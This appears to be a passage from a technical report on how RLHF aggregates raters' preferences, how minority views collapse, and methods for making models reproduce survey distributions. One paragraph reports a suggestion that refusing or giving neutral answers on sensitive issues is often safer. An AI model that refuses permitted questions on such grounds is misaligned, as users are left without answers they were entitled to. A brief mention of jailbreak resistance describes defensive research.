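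The Borda count ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college, where most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are in this group and value a reply at 0.5 if it mentions the grants and 0.6 if it doesn't. The other 20% value a reply at 1 if it mentions the grants and 0 if it doesn't. Mentioning the grants gives an average value of 0.60, compared with 0.48 for leaving them out. But if everyone picks the reply they value more, the reply without the grants wins 80% of the comparisons, and its score is log 4 = 1.39 higher.

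The ranking also depends on which other replies raters see. Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Reply A beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, so its average win rate is 0.60. Reply B loses to A but beats C unanimously, so its average is 0.70, the highest of the three. Without C, A would have won. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count that RLHF inherits. It also points out that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write any number of replies and the set changes during training.

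In a polarized population, the Borda count can favour a reply that nobody agrees with. Suppose there is one reply for each of the five positions in the running example, (0.40, 0.10, 0, 0.10, 0.40), and raters prefer whichever reply is closer to their own position, splitting evenly when two are equally close. Replies 2, 3 and 4 each have an average win rate of 0.525 against the other replies, and replies 1 and 5 have 0.4625. The neutral reply ties for first place, while the two replies that match the views of 80% of people come last, because people in each camp prefer any milder reply to the opposite extreme. The result would change if both camps disliked neutral replies as much as opposing ones.

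### From a small majority to near-unanimity

In the second step, the developer rewards high scores but penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before RLHF. If π(y) is the new probability of answer y and π_ref(y) is the old one, the training objective is to maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

where the second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and β sets the size of the penalty. The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the maximum the derivative with respect to each π(y) has to equal the same constant λ:

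r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − β = λ.

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's probability is therefore proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β).

For two answers with a 60/40 split, the scores differ by log 1.5. The odds of the majority's answer are the reference odds times 1.5 to the power 1/β. If the reference model finds the two answers equally likely, β = 1 gives odds of 1.5, or 60/40. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰ = 57.7, or about 98/2. The table gives the final probability of the majority's answer for other starting points:

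| Reference probability of the majority's answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 87% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% |

Even when the reward model is accurate, a low β exaggerates whatever majority exists, and a lopsided reference model can suppress either side of the split, including the majority. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse." They trace it mainly to the reference model and find that a smaller β worsens the bias.

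Lopsided reference probabilities seem to be common for full replies. When Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of replies from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model usually assigned one reply nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect length is the reason, since a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and longer replies have more tokens. Length matters less for one-letter survey answers.

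### Matching the reward model

To fix this, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for variety, −log π(y). The developer then maximizes the average of r(y) − log π(y). The optimum is proportional to exp(r(y)) and doesn't depend on a reference model or β, so a 60/40 split in preferences stays 60/40. They prove that no other bonus or penalty has this property, apart from adding terms that don't affect the optimum.

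In practice, the pure version of the method produced gibberish. A language model can write an enormous number of replies, nearly all of them meaningless, and the bonus rewards spreading probability over them. The perplexity of OPT-1.3B (lower usually means more natural text) rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the bonus only to replies that were reasonably likely under the reference model, and kept the usual penalty for the rest.

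This version reduced the divergence between the language model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But Llama's replies more than doubled in length and became less varied as measured by entropy, the standard measure, even though the method is meant to preserve variety. The test also used the reward model's preferences as its target rather than people's actual preferences.

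Matching the reward model is enough to match the public when there are two answers, but not when there are five. In the running example, replies 2, 3 and 4 have equal fitted scores, and replies 1 and 5 score 0.20 lower. A model that matches these scores perfectly gives the five replies with probabilities (0.18, 0.22, 0.22, 0.22, 0.18). Its total variation distance from the public is 0.45, slightly worse than the 0.40 for a uniform guess. Fitting a single set of scores to the raters' rankings had already removed the division into camps.

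### Methods that keep the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, the reward model predicts a mean and a variance for each reply. The share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between replies, r², is lower when there is more hidden context. They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the mixture without knowing which rater had which instructions.

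They also used the ranges to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful replies. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply for 25% of these prompts. Another version of their method predicts a probability for each of several score levels. It preferred the harmful reply for 32% of the prompts when it ranked replies by their average score, but for 13% when it ranked them by a score near the bottom of each range. Ranking by the low score is useful for safety, but it penalizes replies that people disagree about. On a political question, it would push a model towards replies that offend nobody, not towards the public's distribution of views.

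Chakraborty and colleagues instead sort raters into groups according to their choices, fit a reward model to each group, and train the language model to maximize the score of the lowest-scoring group. They first showed the problem with film reviews, where most raters wanted positive replies and a minority wanted concise ones. Training on a single reward made the replies very positive but did not make them concise. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, outperformed existing methods in tests on GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B.

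As with any rule that puts the worst-served group first, the groups' sizes don't affect the result. Suppose two groups want opposite answers, and each gets a reward of 1 for its own answer and 0 for the other. Without a reference penalty, the model gives each answer half the time, whether the groups split 60/40 or 97/3.

Two proposals from 2025 try to represent people proportionally without knowing which group each rater belongs to. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want each reply's probability to be close to the share of people who rank it first. Pairwise choices reveal only an upper limit on that share. If 40% of people prefer reply 1 to reply 2, at most 40% can rank reply 1 first. For each reply, they take the lowest such share over all its rivals, uᵢ, and set

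π(i) = uᵢ / Σ uⱼ.

With two replies and a 60/40 split, this gives 60/40. In general, every reply gets at least a fraction 1/Σuⱼ of its proportional share, and a developer can calculate that fraction from the pairwise data. Kim and colleagues also limit the gain from misreporting preferences, so a group with a share w of the population can't raise its favourite reply's probability above (w + 1)/2.

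In the running example, u is 0.4 for the two extreme replies and 0.5 for the other three, so the sum is 2.3 and the guarantee is only 43% of a proportional share. The table compares the result with the earlier methods, assuming a reference model that gives all five replies equal probability.

| Source of the probabilities | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
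| The public | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Standard RLHF, β = 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Matching the reward model | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Population-proportional method | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Kim and colleagues found that a proportional method represented more people's favourites than standard RLHF but made recommendations that people preferred less often. They used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and measured how often people preferred a method's recommendation to a random film. Standard RLHF won 78% of the time but gave some films that people ranked first no chance of being recommended. The proportional method won 60% of the time and gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B with the proportional method to name favourite colours, the worst-represented colour received only 9% of its share,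 compared with 0% under direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

Halpern and colleagues train several reward models and give each a weight. The set is pairwise-calibrated if, for every pair of replies, the total weight of the reward models that score one reply higher equals the share of people who prefer that reply. They prove that the number of reward models needed for an average squared error of ε is at most proportional to 1/ε. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so they add reward models one at a time, each trained on the remaining errors.

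On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models often had a lower error than the best possible single model that always predicts the majority's choice. Such a single model is easy to beat, because it has a squared error of 0.16 on a pair where people split 60/40, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry score can predict the 60% exactly. The main advantage of having several reward models is that a developer can train a separate language model on each one and sample among them, which preserves a minority's preferences through language model training.

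No method that pools anonymous pairwise choices can always tell a polarized population from one that isn't, however well it is trained. Suppose one reply is against a policy, one is neutral and one is in favour. In a polarized population, half the people rank them in that order and half in reverse. In a second population, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50/50 in both populations, although nobody in the first ranks the neutral reply first and a third of people in the second do. Kim and colleagues' method gives each reply a probability of one third in both cases, and a perfectly calibrated set of reward models could correspond to either. Collecting full rankings, or asking people for their favourite reply, would distinguish the two populations.

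In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem by giving the model the target distribution. They found that DPO increased the score advantage of replies that expressed majority views, while the advantage for minority views was negative and kept falling. In their method, group distributional preference optimization, the model first produces a token for a belief, such as strong agreement, and then a reply that expresses it. Training matches the probabilities of the belief tokens to the population's distribution. It also uses pairwise choices to improve the replies for each belief, so opposing preferences no longer cancel out.

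They tested the method on GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, using synthetic conversations based on survey answers from the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, and real film reviews. DPO moved the models further from the target distribution, while their method moved them steadily closer. In the running example, the method's target would be the public's distribution, including its camps. But the developer needs to know that distribution beforehand, so the method is much like fine-tuning on survey answers, which the next section covers.

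### How much satisfaction averaging can cost

Even someone who cares only about average satisfaction has reason to worry about standard RLHF. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to users to the average value the method delivers. In the Pell Grant example, leaving out the grants gives a ratio of 0.60/0.48 = 1.25.

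They assume that people themselves choose by a Bradley-Terry formula, preferring one reply to another with probability σ(b × (difference in value)), where values lie between 0 and 1 and b measures how reliably people pick the reply they value more. Unreliable choices carry some information about how strongly people prefer a reply, because people make more mistakes when they care less. With b = 1, 53% of choices in the Pell Grant example favour mentioning the grants, which is the better reply on average. With b = 10, only 42% do.

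If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) × (e^b + 1)/(e^b − 1),

which is 1.08 for b = 1, 2.5 for b = 5 and 5.0 for b = 10. One method reaches this limit. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote. Without a reference penalty, the distortion of standard RLHF is at least about b when b is large, or twice the limit. With a constraint to stay near the reference model, it can grow exponentially with b.

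Low distortion is a different goal from matching opinion. Given a 51/49 split, Nash learning without a reference constraint always gives the majority's answer, as standard RLHF does. In the running example, Nash learning would never give reply 1 or reply 5, because reply 2 beats reply 1 and reply 4 beats reply 5.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to subgroups, which may overlap, by letting the model's answers depend on which groups a user belongs to. As the data grow, the method's distortion for every group, measured against the best single mix of answers for that group, approaches Gölz and colleagues' limit. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, the distortion approaches 1. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared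 with 1.28 under Nash learning.

Having more groups requires little extra data, but having small groups requires much more. The error for a group depends on how many raters it has, so if a group makes up 3% of raters, reaching the same precision for it as for all raters together takes about 33 times as many raters in total. The developer also has to choose the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to.

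### When one answer is enough

Most requests don't ask what the public thinks. Someone who asks for a bug fix, for example, wants code that works. If 60% of raters recognize the correct fix, a model that gives it 98% of the time is better than one that makes the raters' mistakes as often as they do. Xiao and colleagues want to match preferences only where there is no single correct answer. Wu and Bodhwani likewise accept that aggregation can be useful when a system has to choose one action.

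Giving a single answer makes sense even for some matters of taste. Suppose 60% of users prefer a short reply, 40% prefer a long one, and the model can't tell them apart. If it always writes a short reply, it satisfies 60% of users, but if it writes short replies 60% of the time and long ones otherwise, it satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Averaging is also fairly harmless when raters' disagreements are random noise of the same kind for every reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the fitted scores then rank replies by their average value.

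Averaging does harm when a reply matters much more to some people than to others and the model doesn't know who is asking, as with the Pell Grants. Giving each reply as often as raters prefer it would help only a little, since four in five low-income students would still not hear about the money. The assistant would do better to ask about the student's circumstances or mention the grants briefly to everyone. Developers can also ask raters how much better one reply is than another, because even unlimited pairwise choices don't always show which reply has the higher average value.

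On contested political and moral questions, an assistant trained this way may give nearly every user the view that a small majority of raters preferred. Halpern and colleagues suggest that on highly sensitive issues, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than matching the raters. Raters might agree, since someone with strong views about abortion may still prefer an assistant that doesn't take sides. Raters' choices between replies are evidence of how they want an assistant to behave, which isn't the same as their opinion on the question.

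When a model is used to simulate a population, averaging does harm on every question that divides people. The argument based on user satisfaction doesn't apply, because nobody needs the best answer from a simulated respondent. The developer should train the model on people's own answers, or at least check whether RLHF has narrowed the distribution of its responses.

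## Training and prompting models to reproduce survey distributions

Developers who have survey data can fine-tune a model directly on the distribution they want it to reproduce. They can also leave the model unchanged and either correct its predictions or look for a better prompt. Fine-tuning has the strongest evidence, but most of that evidence comes from small open models answering multiple-choice questions.

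### Fine-tuning on a group and a question

Each training example consists of a group, a question and the group's survey shares. The developer gives the model a short description of the group, such as people living in the southern United States, followed by the question and its lettered options. The text stops just before the answer, where the model gives each letter a score. The usual formula for token probabilities turns these scores into shares, qₖ, and the developer compares them with the group's real shares, pₖ, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the loss:

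loss = Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ).

Training minimizes the average loss over all pairs of groups and questions. The slope of the loss with respect to an option's score is qₖ − pₖ, so each step raises the scores of options whose shares are too low in the model's answers and lowers the scores of those whose shares are too high. If a model spreads its answers evenly over the five options of the running example, the slopes are (−0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, −0.2). Subtracting each slope from its option's score changes the model's shares from 0.20 each to (0.24, 0.18, 0.16, 0.18, 0.24) and lowers the loss from 0.60 to 0.42 bits. Real training changes the model's internal weights, which affect its answers to every question, so it takes many small steps.

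The order of the two distributions in the loss matters. In the running example, a model that always answers 1 has an infinite loss. With the order reversed, its loss is only 1.3 bits, so training would do less to stop a model from ignoring one camp.

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) applied this method to SubPOP, a dataset of about 70,000 group-question pairs that they built from 3,362 American survey questions. They chose large polls partly because pollsters adjust them to match the population, for example by post-stratification, whereas nobody balances the text that models learn from.

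They fine-tuned four base models on 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, with answers from 22 groups. They then tested the models on OpinionQA, whose surveys they had kept out of the training data, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the groups' real answers for two of the four models. Results for the versions without fine-tuning use the best prompt.

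| Source of the prediction | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-2-7B, prompted | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama-3-70B, prompted | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled human answers | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Llama-2-7B barely beat a uniform guess before fine-tuning, but afterwards it beat a prompted model ten times its size. The paper reports that fine-tuning reduced the distance between the models' answers and the groups' answers on OpinionQA by 32% to 46%, although the figures in its main table give 32% to 40%. Even the best fine-tuned model was about three times as far from the groups' answers as a resample of the same people was.

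Suh and colleagues also tested Modular Pluralism, a method that combines models trained on text from different communities. It cut the error rate for predicting a group's most popular answer from 72.7% to 55.6%, but its predictions were at a distance of 0.285 from the full distribution of answers, much farther than a uniform guess.

Fine-tuning helped for all 22 groups. For Llama-2-7B, it closed 38% to 54% of the gap between the prompted model and the human resample, perhaps because every group had the same number of training examples. The gap shrank about as much for groups missing from the training data, including all four age groups.

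The fine-tuned model also used the description of the group. People's answers differ more when their education levels are further apart. The model reproduced this pattern across six levels after fine-tuning on only two, but didn't reproduce it before fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the fine-tuned model puts groups in roughly the right order, but the gaps between them could still be too wide or too narrow.

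More training data would improve results only slowly. A quarter of the data gave 72% to 78% of the improvement achieved with the full set. Suh and colleagues extrapolate that a dataset 25 times as large, with about 80,000 questions for the same 22 groups, would reduce Mistral-7B's distance from 0.096 to 0.07, still more than twice that of the human resample.

### How much depends on knowing the group

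A model can get better at reproducing survey distributions without learning anything about a particular group, for example by learning how people in general use a certain kind of scale. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested for this by fine-tuning seven models with the same loss on World Values Survey questions from 46 countries, then evaluating them on other countries and other questions.

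Fine-tuning raised the seven models' average similarity to the human answers (1 − JSD) from 0.71 to 0.82. When the researchers replaced the country in each test prompt with a random one, the fine-tuned models still scored 0.79, so about three-quarters of the gain didn't depend on naming the right country. Naming the right country added about 0.03 after fine-tuning, up from only about 0.005 before.

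Fine-tuning generalized less well to new questions than to new countries. After fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.88 on familiar questions in eight African countries left out of training, but 0.78 on new questions there. Shuffling the answer options removed about a quarter of its gain on the familiar questions, so the model had partly learned where on the list people's answers tend to fall. The answers of all the models, fine-tuned or not, also varied less between countries than people's answers do.

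Cao and colleagues report that the Kullback-Leibler loss beat three alternatives, including cross-entropy. This is puzzling because cross-entropy against the full human distribution has the same gradients as the Kullback-Leibler loss. Either their cross-entropy loss used a different target, such as the most popular answer, or results vary a lot between training runs.

### Beating the training sample

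A developer who already has some answers to a question can use the distribution of those answers as the prediction. Huang, Li and Shao (2025) used this as their baseline in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*. They trained models on small random samples from five large surveys and compared the results with the full surveys. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.135 for the sample itself, 0.119 for Qwen3-32B fine-tuned directly on the sample, and 0.103 for Qwen3-32B trained with their own method. By Jensen-Shannon divergence, direct fine-tuning was no better than the sample.

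Distribution shift alignment starts with ordinary fine-tuning. The second stage takes pairs of groups that differ in one characteristic, such as rural and urban people who are otherwise alike. It ranks the answers within each group and measures how far the answer at each rank shifts between the two groups. Pooling this shift over all pairs that differ in the same way gives a steadier estimate than a small group's own answers. Training then pulls the prediction for the smaller group in each pair towards the larger group's distribution plus the pooled shift.

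This method uses data from larger groups to help estimate the opinions of smaller ones, as multilevel regression does. It assumes that each characteristic has the same effect regardless of the others. If a degree raises agreement among younger people and lowers it among older people, as in the raking example, the pooled shift could be close to zero and wrong for both age groups.

Huang and colleagues estimate that their method needs 53% to 69% less real data to reach the same accuracy. They compared it with prompting, other kinds of fine-tuning and the raw sample, but not with multilevel regression, which may achieve some of this reduction without a language model.

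### Correcting the predictions instead of the model

Developers who can't retrain a model can correct its output. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* fits a regression that uses the share a model predicts for an option to estimate the share of people who choose it. Suppose the model predicts (0.60, 0.20, 0.20, 0) for a four-option question and people's actual answers are split (0.25, 0.50, 0.10, 0.15). The regression learns from four pairs of numbers, the first being 0.60 and 0.25. On new questions, it corrects each option separately and rescales the results to add up to 1.

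Across 15 models and three surveys, this calibration improved the match in 94.8% of settings. The average improvement was 16.3 points on OpinionQA's scale, where 100 is a perfect match. The calibration needed between one and ten example distributions.

This easy improvement deserves some suspicion, because the corrected shares may not depend on the model's predictions. The correction always gives two options with the same predicted share the same corrected share, so a uniform prediction stays uniform. For prompts without a profile, nine of the 15 corrected World Values Survey scores in the main results are exactly 80.3, even though those nine come from four different models and three ways of reading the distribution. That would happen if the regression gave every option the same share whatever the model predicted, and a uniform guess can score about 80 on this scale.

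Calibration also improved the worst predictions the most. Averaged over the five main models, again without a profile, it raised the score for repeated sampling from 64.0 to 84.6, but the score for stated percentages only from 80.1 to 85.1.

Calibration improved the match for some groups and worsened it for others, which is expected when every group gets the same correction. For example, flattening the predictions worsens the match for a group whose members nearly all give the same answer.

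### Stating a distribution and answering in line with it

Meister and colleagues illustrated what they call the knowledge-to-simulation gap by telling a model how often a biased coin lands heads. The model could repeat the probability and write a believable string of 30 flips, but its token probabilities for a single flip were badly wrong.

The gap on survey questions is the increase in distance from the human answers when a model writes out 30 sample answers instead of stating percentages. It ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 44% for Anthropic's Opus. Part of the gap is noise, since even a perfect sampler's 30 answers would have a total variation distance of 0.115 from the human answers. Much of the error in GPT-4's token probabilities came from concentrating too heavily on a few options, since adjusting the temperature halved their distance from the human answers, to 0.273.

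In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three open models to answer World Values Survey questions as people from particular countries. On 37% of the questions, the option to which a model gave the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest token probability. The stated percentages were slightly too even, with a normalized entropy of 0.83 to 0.87 compared with 0.77 for people, while the token probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51.

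Stated percentages that are too even can produce misleading matches. When the prompt named no country, Mongolia was the second-closest match to OLMo-3.1-32B's percentages among 66 countries and regions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Mongolians' answers being spread almost evenly over the options.

They propose mixing the two distributions:

D = w × token probabilities + (1 − w) × stated percentages.

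They choose w so that the mixture usually has the same top answer as the token probabilities while staying close to the stated percentages. Across six models, the top answers then agreed 95.6% of the time, up from 71.6%, but the total variation distance from human answers rose from 0.288 to 0.338.

The mixture is calculated outside the model, so it doesn't change the model's own answers. Suppose a model states the running example's distribution perfectly but always answers 3. With w = 0.3, the mixture is (0.28, 0.07, 0.30, 0.07, 0.28). The mixture's most likely answer is now 3, which matches the model's behaviour, but the mixture doesn't describe the public, where nobody chose 3, or the model, which always answers 3.

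If a model's answers have to reflect the distribution, the developer needs to test them in the same format and at the same temperature that people will receive them. Fine-tuning as in SubPOP changes the relevant probabilities directly, but samples follow those probabilities only at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0, a model that had perfectly learned the paid raters' weighted distribution (48% agree, 20% neutral, 32% disagree) would agree every time. In a simulation, the developer can instead sample a view from the stated percentages, as described earlier, then ask the model to write as someone who holds it.

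### Prompting for a distribution

In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared two prompts for GPT-4o-mini. One had the model answer each question 20 times as a member of a group, and the other asked what percentage of the group would choose each answer. They compared the results with the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans, which they divided into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology.

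On 84 questions, the stated percentages fitted the group's distribution better than the simulated individuals did in 77.3% of cases, and its mean better in 72.7%. The simulated individuals often gave the same answer all 20 times, and their standard deviation differed from the human one by about ten times as much, on average, as that of the stated percentages. The simulated individuals did better mainly where nearly everyone in the group agreed.

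The stated percentages were less accurate for conservative groups, but the errors were fairly predictable. A regression using only the question's text, the group and the prompt explained about half the variation in error on new questions, so a pollster could decide in advance which questions and groups to cover with real interviews. The same approach failed for simulated individuals. Gong and colleagues tested only one model, which is now old.

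In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) build a country's distribution from many prompts, without survey answers. A model picks the characteristics that matter for a question, and the researchers multiply their population shares to get a weight for each combination. In the raking example, this would put 0.45 × 0.35 = 16% of people in the group under 40 with a degree, when the true share is 20%. A model then writes several perspectives for each group and predicts a distribution of answers for each perspective. The researchers average these distributions within each group, then across groups.

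With four open models, this reduced the Jensen-Shannon distance by 8.4% to 26.4% compared with Modular Pluralism on GlobalOpinionQA and a set of its health questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, using one perspective per group instead of several increased the distance from 0.21 to 0.31 for countries, and from 0.27 to 0.38 for subgroups that the researchers reconstructed from real survey data.

Weighting all groups equally worked slightly better than weighting them by population. Wu and colleagues found larger errors for the groups with larger weights, so equal weighting reduced the influence of the worst predictions. This result is not an argument against post-stratification, because correct population weights would give the right total if every group's predicted distribution were right.

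Their method also beat fine-tuning in the style of Cao and colleagues on three of the four models. However, fine-tuning left Qwen2.5-7B with a distance of 0.539, worse than the 0.394 for a simple prompt. In the original study, fine-tuning had helped all seven models. The evaluation method may partly explain the difference. Wu and colleagues read distributions at a temperature of 0.1 and cut off the least likely options. If they evaluated the fine-tuned models the same way, even one that had learned a 48/20/32 split perfectly would appear to choose the 48% answer every time. These settings distort the results of their own method less, because it averages over many perspectives.

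### Agreement with individuals and fit to the distribution

A prompt can make a model better at predicting individuals' answers but worse at reproducing the population's distribution of answers. Suppose 50 of 100 people say yes and 50 say no. With one prompt, a model gets 35 of each group right. Its 15 mistakes in each direction cancel out, so it predicts an even split. With another prompt, it gets all 50 yes answers and 30 of the no answers right. Its accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but all 20 mistakes are no answers predicted as yes, so it predicts that 70% of people say yes.

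Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, looked for such cases with three models, six prompts and two questions about vaccines. The models predicted the answers of 340 Americans from six characteristics. The researchers measured agreement with individuals by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance:

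κ = 1 − E / [sₘ² + sₕ² + (m − h)²],

where E is the average squared error, sₘ² and sₕ² are the variances of the model's and the people's answers, and m and h are their means.

Kappa can rise even when errors grow. For example, people's answers and the model's might have the same mean, but variances of 1 and 0.25 respectively. If the average squared error is 0.8, kappa is 0.36. If a new prompt raises the model's variance to 1 and the error to 1.2, kappa rises to 0.40. In Huang and Lee's study, kappa rose in 23 of 24 comparisons, but the average squared error also rose in eight of those.

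Formal prompts, which mostly listed the person's characteristics as a record, raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's kappa by 0.046 for confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety. But they also increased its Wasserstein distance from the real answers by 0.036 and its average squared error by 0.017.

The trade-off was an exception. Of the 24 changes in distribution, 17 were distinguishable from zero, and 15 of those were improvements. The two deteriorations involved the same model and question. A developer should therefore check both measures but not expect one to get worse whenever the other improves.

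A conventional regression using the same six characteristics fitted both distributions better than any of the models under the basic prompt. Its Wasserstein distance on the question of whether vaccines are safe was 0.16, compared with 0.38 to 0.67 for the models. The models almost never chose the neutral option on this question, although 26% of people did.

### New topics, dates and kinds of answer

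In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned the small Llama-3.2-1B on OpinionQA and reduced the average Wasserstein distance on new questions from 0.22 to 0.13. In a test with Pew surveys on eight topics, training on one topic improved the match on others in all but one combination. The largest gains were between related topics, such as politics and trust in institutions.

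Some of this transfer may have little to do with opinions. A model that learns to spread its answers more realistically on one topic will probably do so on others. Applying one temperature adjustment to all questions reduced the distance to 0.17, a reduction more than half as large as the one from fine-tuning.

Predicting later opinions is harder to test. Suh and colleagues leave changes over time as an open question, and their data can't answer it because some of their training surveys are newer than some of their test surveys. Jo used only surveys from 2016 to 2020 to limit the effects of time. A proper test would train on older surveys, predict newer ones, and compare the predictions with the results of the last poll. That baseline could be hard to beat, since in the Korean media survey described earlier, the previous year's results were more accurate than any estimate from 100 new respondents.

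The models can also change. When Huang and Lee repeated their basic prompt one to two months later, GPT-5.4-mini's distribution for vaccine safety had moved closer to the human one and Claude Sonnet 4.6's had moved further away. They couldn't tell whether the companies had updated the models or the answers varied from run to run.

Open-ended questions are harder than multiple-choice ones. Jo also trained the model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people answer questions such as what people read besides books. On new questions, the average total variation distance fell by about 0.07, but only to 0.67. On about 20% of questions, none of the model's answers matched a human one, down from 30% before training. As a side effect of the training, the model cut off about a third of its short stories and often told jokes without the punchline.

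Training on OpinionQA's lettered options had the opposite problem. It lowered the model's scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but Jo saw no clear difference in its free-form replies, including those about the death penalty and universal healthcare. Jo read the output informally and tested only one small model, but the result suggests that a developer could match a poll on the death penalty option by option without changing what the model writes when a user asks about it.

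## Whether an assistant should answer in proportion to the public

Even if a developer could make an assistant's answers follow a poll exactly, they would still need a reason to do it. The case for having an assistant answer in proportion to the public runs roughly like this:

1. A widely used assistant influences what people think.
2. Contested questions have no answer that everyone accepts, so the assistant can't simply give the right one.
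3. Fairness requires each view to get a share of that influence equal to its share of the public.
4. The assistant should therefore give each view as often as the public holds it.

There is some truth in each of the first three claims, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

### Influence on opinion

The claim about influence is the easiest to accept. Sorensen and colleagues cite two 2023 studies as evidence that opinionated advice from AI affects people's later judgments. With many millions of users, an assistant could shift public opinion even if it rarely changed anyone's mind.

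Proportional answering has a real advantage here. Suppose a share p of users support a policy, and anyone who hears the opposite view from the assistant changes their mind with probability s. If the assistant supports the policy in a share q of its replies, then (1 − p)qs of users become supporters and p(1 − q)s stop being supporters. The net change in support is

s[(1 − p)q − p(1 − q)] = s(q − p),

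which is zero only if q = p. With 60% support and s = 0.1, an assistant that always gives the majority's view raises support to 64%, while one that answers in proportion leaves it at 60%. A balanced reply can shift the total too. If it changes the minds of a tenth of each camp, support falls to 58%, because the larger camp has more people to lose.

But many users change their minds even though the overall shares stay stable. Under proportional answering, 2.4% of users switch in each direction, and chance decides which users hear the opposite view. People who change their minds after reading both sides' arguments at least have a better reason. Keeping the shares stable is also a poor aim when the majority is mistaken.

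### Disagreement about facts and values

The public is often divided on questions that have a correct answer. If 30% of people wrongly believe that a vaccine is dangerous, an assistant that answers in proportion gives false medical information to three in ten of the users who ask. The argument for answering in proportion can therefore apply only to questions of value, and the developer has to separate those from questions of fact. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, criticized OpenAI's published rules for its models because they seemed to let popular opinion determine "attention and truth." It proposed making models more aware of the difference between facts and values.

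*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) contrasts moral questions with a famous contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The guesses could be checked against the ox's true weight, and their average was very close. The paper calls it a category error to treat morality the same way, and argues that an average moral judgment often reflects the majority's view without being correct. Its example is prejudice against Roma people, which most people in some parts of Europe share. Answering in proportion to the public avoids averaging, but an assistant matched to one of those places would still express the prejudice to most users who asked.

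Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the assistant to reasonable answers. If views A, B and C have 50%, 30% and 20% support and the developer rules out C, the assistant would give A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%. This prevents the worst replies, but the developer now decides which views count, a decision proportional answering was supposed to avoid.

Polls are also an unreliable measure of people's values. Americans are much more willing to support government spending on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare," so an assistant's politics could depend on which wording a pollster chose. Many respondents have thought about the question for only a few seconds. A developer could try to match the views people would reach after discussing the issue, but would have far less data.

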